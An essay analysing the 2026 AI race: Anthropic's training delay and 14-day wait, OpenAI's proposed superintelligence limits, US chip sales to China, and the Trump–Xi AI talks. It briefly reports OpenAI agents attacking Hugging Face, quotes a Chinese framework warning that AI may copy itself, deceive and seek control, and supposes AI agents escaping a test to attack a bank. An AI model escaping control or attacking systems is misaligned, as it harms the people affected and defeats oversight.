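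Most of the leading companies said they wanted a slower race, and at least two made a specific commitment. One would expect this if they were in a trust dilemma, but a company would also say it if it hoped that others would slow down while it didn't. Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea of a slower race, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators, but thezvi reports that the laboratories aren't giving them the full access of an employee, because they have intellectual property to protect. This is the trade-off Vaynman and Coe describe in arms control, although here the companies are in the same country and the inspectors don't work for a rival. If private companies can't solve it among themselves, governments will probably find it much harder.

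### The delay and the fourteen days

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and it is the best test so far of what a company will give up without one. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. If the work isn't good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

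Delaying the pre-training of its next model has set Anthropic back in some visible ways. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Several had come from the teams that make models more capable. Small-scale research continued and will make up part of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

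Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. The complaint is fair, but the delay probably did happen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a postponement of more than a month, and a company can get into serious legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus.

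The purpose of the delay is harder to interpret, because a company that wants to win also has good reason to stop rivals from stealing its model. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to keep a long lead, recommended this kind of security. The alignment work is better evidence of restraint, although a model that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, six more weeks of testing would cut a 20% risk of disaster only to about 17%.

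Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security research may continue. The wait is meant to give people time to study each generation of AI before it builds the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend it.

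The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own rule so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the most dangerous capabilities are six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The law Amodei proposes, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to what he says the world needs.

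Even these totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited for the new one. Still, the difference between the 14 days and the 60 to 90 days suggests roughly how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its rivals must wait too.

On the same day, OpenAI published the statement *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would relax these limits as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their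 scores hard to compare. This would seriously weaken a shared limit, since a rival could think a company was cheating when the company believed it was complying.

Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They write that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future. Read literally, this is close to Arthur Compton's view that defeat was better than ending mankind. But they compare only building superintelligence badly with not building it at all. They don't rank the outcome that worries people who fear a rival, in which OpenAI holds back and someone else builds it.

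### Fear, money and staff

Fear of a competitor is only one reason to hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A leader can gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. Amodei himself described the financial incentive in January, writing that AI could earn "trillions of dollars per year" and calling this "the trap", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

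Anthropic has a strong financial reason to hurry. By thezvi's reading of its accounts, the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. That is about twelve years of revenue at its July to September rate, when it took in $16.8 billion. It can honour these commitments only if it keeps growing very quickly, and for that it probably needs better models. It would have this reason to hurry even if it trusted every competitor completely. In the filing, Anthropic also presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei said that fully automating this work, with no humans involved, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic automates most of the work but not all of it, though it would be under great commercial pressure to keep automating more.

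CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, as saying that the company is asking investors "to fund a race" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise doesn't show that the market rewarded the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and Amodei had also revealed that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which sent several software companies' shares down.

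Fear, revenue and the need to attract staff all make companies hurry, so we can't tell from their haste alone which matters most. But a company that wants revenue should hurry to release models, while one that fears a rival gaining a decisive advantage should hurry its internal research even when it has nothing to sell. Holding back Mythos for four months is hard to explain by revenue alone. However, by Tech Trenches' account, Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule while it delayed the training run, as one would expect of a company protecting its sales.

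It also matters who the rival is. Musk especially feared a victory by DeepMind. A company with his fear would speed up when a rival it distrusts gets close, and relax if the leader were one it trusts. A company that cares about revenue would worry about losing customers to either. Researchers could use a company's internal plans to tell which motive is at work, by comparing how it reacted to similar advances by different competitors. The founding emails suggest that such documents exist, but that it may take a lawsuit to see them.

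The most useful test of whether AI companies are racing mainly out of fear of a rival or mainly for customers would be a pause that outsiders could verify. Suppose evaluators confirmed that OpenAI had stopped training for three months. If Anthropic was racing mainly because it feared what OpenAI might build, it could slow down too without losing anything it cared about, whereas if it mainly wanted customers, it could use the three months to take them from OpenAI. The pauses of 2026 were too short and too private to show which motive was stronger. Evaluators with the access that Amodei promised in September could find out during the next pause, if the companies let them publish their findings.

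## What the American and Chinese governments have said and done

Amodei argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and American politicians make the same argument about China. The argument's strength depends partly on whether the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence.

A government can be eager to lead in AI for revenue or better weapons without believing that superintelligence is near. Politicians speak of a "race" in either case, so their actions are often better evidence of their beliefs than their statements.

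### How the race became American policy

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to keep up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. But the plan aimed at industrial growth, which is a very different goal from building a superintelligence first, and hardly anyone in either government was discussing superintelligence at the time.

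After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas became popular among American policymakers, according to Transformer: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whichever country had it first would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month before ChatGPT's release, and it came to see such restrictions as the best way to stop China from reaching AGI first. It probably came closer than any other American administration to holding all the beliefs behind the fear.

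Rendall and colleagues report that in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress but has no power to start such a programme.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that cites this recommendation, reads like the work of people who sincerely hold the fear. It argues that American laboratories may be right that they are about to build superintelligence, and that superintelligence could give its owner an unmatched strategic advantage. It also argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The report asks the government to help protect the laboratories urgently, as anyone who believes this should want. More than a year later, the AI Futures Project still judged that neither Anthropic nor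 OpenAI was secure even against current AI agents, so the government hasn't acted as if it shared this alarm.

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. It expected the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Most of the plan's proposals were about cutting regulation, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI to allies, though it also called for more research on how to understand and control AI systems. This is mainly a race for market share, which has no end point. A government that expected a decisive advantage within a few years would care much less about whose chips and models other countries bought.

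### What American leaders said in September 2026

In September 2026, while warnings from AI researchers were widely reported, some Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson said that rushing rules into law would mean the United States "will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote in capital letters that whoever wins AI wins.

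Cruz's remark resembles the earlier calculation in which the rival is certain to build and both projects are equally dangerous. In that case, any enmity at all is enough to make a government build. But Cruz assumed that somebody would build the robots, which is the point in dispute. Which country builds them also matters only if they obey their owners, since a robot that nobody controls is about as dangerous to Americans wherever it was made.

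Whether Johnson was right depends on how much a law would slow companies down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt. That is plausible for light rules. A law that delayed American companies by two weeks would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. It is less plausible for the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days that Amodei later proposed. Over six generations of models, those delays could add up to more than the whole lead.

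When Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", he may not have meant superintelligence in the strict sense. His administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026), and Trump was repeating his September slogan with the new name. That week he also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He probably would not have given that as his objection if he thought the country's survival was at stake.

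Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says the United States must stay ahead, but he gives a more immediate reason, which would apply even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. He says attackers are using Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

### Selling chips to a rival

A country in an intelligence explosion would need advanced chips more than almost anything else, so a government's decisions about who may buy them are good evidence of what it believes. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". The Next Web describes controlled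 sales with a 25% "pass-through" of revenue to the American government.

Selling the chips doesn't fit a race for survival. Suppose a government with an enmity of 0.9 thought the sale would raise China's chance of building superintelligence first by one percentage point. If both countries' projects would be safe, the government would expect to lose 0.9% of the value of victory by selling. A government that thought victory would decide the future of the world seems very unlikely to give up that much for a quarter of Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

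Brookings similarly defends the sales, arguing that the critics' concerns depend on superintelligence being imminent. If it isn't, strict controls may fail to stop China while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Brookings also claims that AI progress has plateaued, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of November 2026, but it is right that the disagreement depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Trump has said that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Sales that discourage a Chinese chip industry might help the United States over ten years, but over two years they mostly give China more computing power.

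The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips in November 2026. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the Commerce Department now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using them in foreign data centres. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump called past exports of advanced chips "destructive" and said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he admitted he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers.

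But the H200 stayed on sale. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump even suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That is normal policy for a country that expects to stay one generation ahead for a long time. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2028 could also make the offer, since the race would be over before the chips arrived, but nothing else Trump has said suggests that this was his reasoning.

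Trump's cabinet disagrees about selling chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as in favour of the sales and Bessent as more hawkish. Some policy changes may therefore reflect which official was winning the argument rather than what the government as a whole believed about superintelligence.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker evidence. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. Trump may have asked for no more than this because he didn't think disaster was close, or because he feared China even more than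 an accident and didn't want to bind American companies. The accord is consistent with either explanation.

An opinion piece in The Western Journal concludes that neither the White House nor the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading committee, believes in superintelligence. The chip sales support this conclusion about the White House, at least until the autumn of 2026. But a government can hurry its companies towards superintelligence without believing in it, and the companies may believe in it themselves.

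### Whether companies sold Washington the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how American technology companies and investors used the idea of a race with China to promote policies they wanted. One of the co-authors presents much of the evidence in *Transformer*, including the examples below.

| Who | Claim about China | What they sought or gained |
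|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Lighter regulation |
| Commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, 2021 | China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI | Military contracts, including one worth $249 million |
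| Alex Karp, head of Palantir | Either America would own AI or China and Russia would | Military contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The survival of the free world was at stake | A trillion-dollar building programme; he later started a fund that now manages over $1.5 billion |

Two years before he warned senators about Chinese competitors, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to win over the Chinese government. He began to describe China as a threat when Congress was considering whether to regulate his company. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of an arms race wins AI companies their own government's support.

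But most of this evidence shows only that people who warned about China also gained from the warnings. The Air Force gained from the missile gap too, and some of its officers presumably believed in it. Aschenbrenner's fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which is consistent with opportunism but also with sincere belief in his essay's argument. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

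The companies have also wanted different policies. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls, Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and other companies have cited the Chinese threat to argue for less regulation. Lobbyists can use the idea to support opposite policies, which makes it less likely that a single group invented it for one purpose. Some of the support came from outside the industry. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer was criticising its funder's allies.

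China also has capable models. In August 2026, its best were about seven months behind the best American ones. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

But a country can build excellent models without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Companies may be right about China's capabilities and still have exaggerated its intentions.

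### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have been more willing than Trump to warn about losing control of AI. China's cyberspace regulator wrote in the 2025 version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). The 2026 version adds that AI is increasingly able to deceive. President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and in July he said AI must always remain under human control.

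In the same July speech, he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint about American chip controls. That month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg points out that talk of human control lets China present itself as the responsible power. The warnings may be sincere, but they are easy to make and help China win influence, so they are weak evidence of what its leaders would give up for safety.

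In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in state media that AI was the "core engine" of a new technological revolution. He listed dangers to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited the technology. Much of his concern was about enemies using AI, which is closer to the fear of a rival than to the fear of losing control of AI, though wanting to protect the Party and its data is different from fearing that the first country with superintelligence will rule the world.

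The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier* by calling American appeals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy for holding back a rival. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, but he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible and the United States to keep its chip controls. His proposal probably looked to Beijing rather like the Baruch Plan, in which the country that was ahead offered restraint on terms that preserved its lead.

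Some Chinese scientists are much more alarmed than their government appears to be. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a research paper that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day", according to CBS News. It isn't clear how much influence he has on policy.

### Catching up and racing

Chinese leaders want to catch up. According to Mint, Xi has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally. Qiushi's *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026), a video from the Party's main theoretical journal, promotes an article by Chen Kaihua on how AI is changing scientific research. The video discusses what advantages China has in using AI to achieve an "asymmetric" overtaking of its rivals. The article's subject, AI that speeds up research, is also central to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But the video presents such AI as a chance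 for a country that is behind in science, not as a contest that one side will soon win permanently.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that expected the race to be decided within two years should buy every good chip it can get and pursue self-sufficiency later. If Bessent is right, China is instead giving up computing power now to become independent in the long run.

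There are other explanations for the low orders. Bessent had just defended the administration's chip policy and had a reason to play down the sales. Chinese companies could also rent better chips in foreign data centres until November, so they may have had little use for the H200. And China still cares about American chips. According to Roytburg, Xi asked Trump in September to loosen the controls. Still, a government that believed the race was nearly over would probably take the best chips on offer.

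China has responded urgently to at least one American advance. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. They were worried about hacking rather than world domination. In August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had matched Mythos. This is a small example of the security dilemma, because a tool that helps Americans find and fix flaws in their own software could also help them attack China's.

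Some Chinese companies aim for superintelligence. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, a plan he called the "Touch High Project". This is the closest any Chinese developer has come to announcing an attempt at an intelligence explosion. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

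But a company's ambitions aren't government policy, and Mint found that other Chinese engineers were less excited. Some told the newspaper that the technology was so immature that an existential threat was at most a distant concern, and that they were still at least months behind the Americans. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that researchers in American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things because they are further ahead. If so, Chinese researchers may not stay calm. With a seven-month lag, they would be working in April 2027 with models like those that frightened Americans in September 2026.

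In November the New York Times published an opinion piece that predicted a Chinese "freak-out" over AI. According to *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the piece argued that China would panic and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans who feared that a slowdown would give China the lead should be patient. Global Times called this fiction. Its denial is weak evidence, since a state newspaper would hardly announce a coming panic. But the prediction is speculative, and alarm could make China speed up instead, as alarm over Mythos did.

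In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares American policy to a sprint and Chinese policy to a marathon. He thinks Chinese officials see no reason to slow down because they don't expect their own AI to escape human control soon. In their view, he suggests, Americans can stop if they are worried about what they are building. This agrees with Rendall and colleagues' judgment that China isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence.

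This offers only limited reassurance to someone who wants the United States to pause, because China would catch up during a long enough pause even if it isn't sprinting. If the gap is seven months and Chinese progress continues at its present pace, an American pause could last about seven months before China caught up, or less if China learned from American work in the meantime. That would leave time for a good deal of testing, but not for the extra year or two of research that Amodei wants, unless China slowed down as well.

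The two governments are rivals, but they don't seem to share the same fear. American leaders say the winner will take everything, yet they let China buy some of the chips it would need to win. Chinese leaders worry about falling behind, foreign hackers and threats to the Party, and have said little in public to suggest that they expect superintelligence soon. Each government appears to believe that the other wants to dominate it, so enmity may already be high on both sides. A sudden belief that superintelligence was near could turn an ordinary rivalry into a more dangerous one.

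The rivalry over chips makes each side's suspicions easier to believe. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. After the new rules in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China also controls supplies of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, so it can retaliate without taking military action against Taiwan.

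### The talks of 2026

The two governments began to discuss AI seriously at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May. When reporters asked Trump which guardrails he had discussed, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). CBS News reports that China announced the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but the White House didn't confirm it. Esposito (2026), in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, thought the two governments shared an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but was unsure whether verifiable treaties would follow.

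In September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Two days before he met Xi in Washington, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

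The White House announced two agreements on AI from the summit: a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", but China's statement called the talks a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

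On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he told reporters in Washington that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change from two months earlier, when he had called the warnings a conspiracy, but he didn't explain what the guardrails would be. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

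The Chinese account is vaguer. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it describes a proposal by Xi rather than a specific agreement about weapons. The United States hadn't published its own summary when The Straits Times and CNA reported on the meeting. Neither AsiaOne nor The Straits Times mentions a session of the dialogue that was supposed to meet by November.

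### What either side could check

In a trust dilemma, an agreement helps only if it gives each government better evidence that the other is holding back. None of the commitments so far limits how fast either country develops AI, so even perfect compliance would provide little of that evidence.

| Commitment | Who has confirmed it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, under different names | Whether officials turn up |
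| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Only the incidents that a government reports or that outsiders notice |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent; Xinhua mentions human control more generally | Very little from outside |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump; China promises greater cooperation | Nothing until somebody defines them |

The incident channel is probably the most useful. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack, and an early warning could prevent them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is encouraging that Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel before an equally frightening AI crisis. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would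 qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that had carried out sabotage could also use the channel to claim that it was an accident.

The promise to involve humans in military decisions has a precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer promise seems to cover other weapons too, which would make it even harder to verify. A foreign government can count missiles by satellite but can't see whether a person or a program approved a launch. "Involved" might also mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when a computer recommends it. The promise could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but a country could keep it and still race to superintelligence.

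When he returned from Shenzhen, Bessent described the military agreement and the race as two very different matters, and said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Trump and Xi could therefore cooperate on the agreement without giving up anything in the race. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps as saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

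Specialists disagree about how to make further progress. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety unless the United States keeps the talks narrow and puts maximum pressure on it through export controls. This might work if China came to think it couldn't catch up. But pressure also reinforces China's suspicion that the United States talks about safety to hold it back. The small number of H200 orders also suggests that China would rather build its own chips than make concessions for American ones.

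Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might not be the right proposal to put to China. She would start with easier subjects, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and keeping AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that each country could reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Neither idea requires much trust, but they would do little to bring about the most burdensome precautions, such as long delays, which a fearful government would skip unless it knew that its rival was waiting too.

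At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises. The order is sensible, but a ban on biological weapons is hard to check, as the Soviet Union's secret programme showed. Outsiders would have as much trouble telling what a biologist was asking an AI. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered one.

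Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then Trump was weaker at home, because the Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the Democrats to push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, and so far nothing in the agreements would bind his successor.
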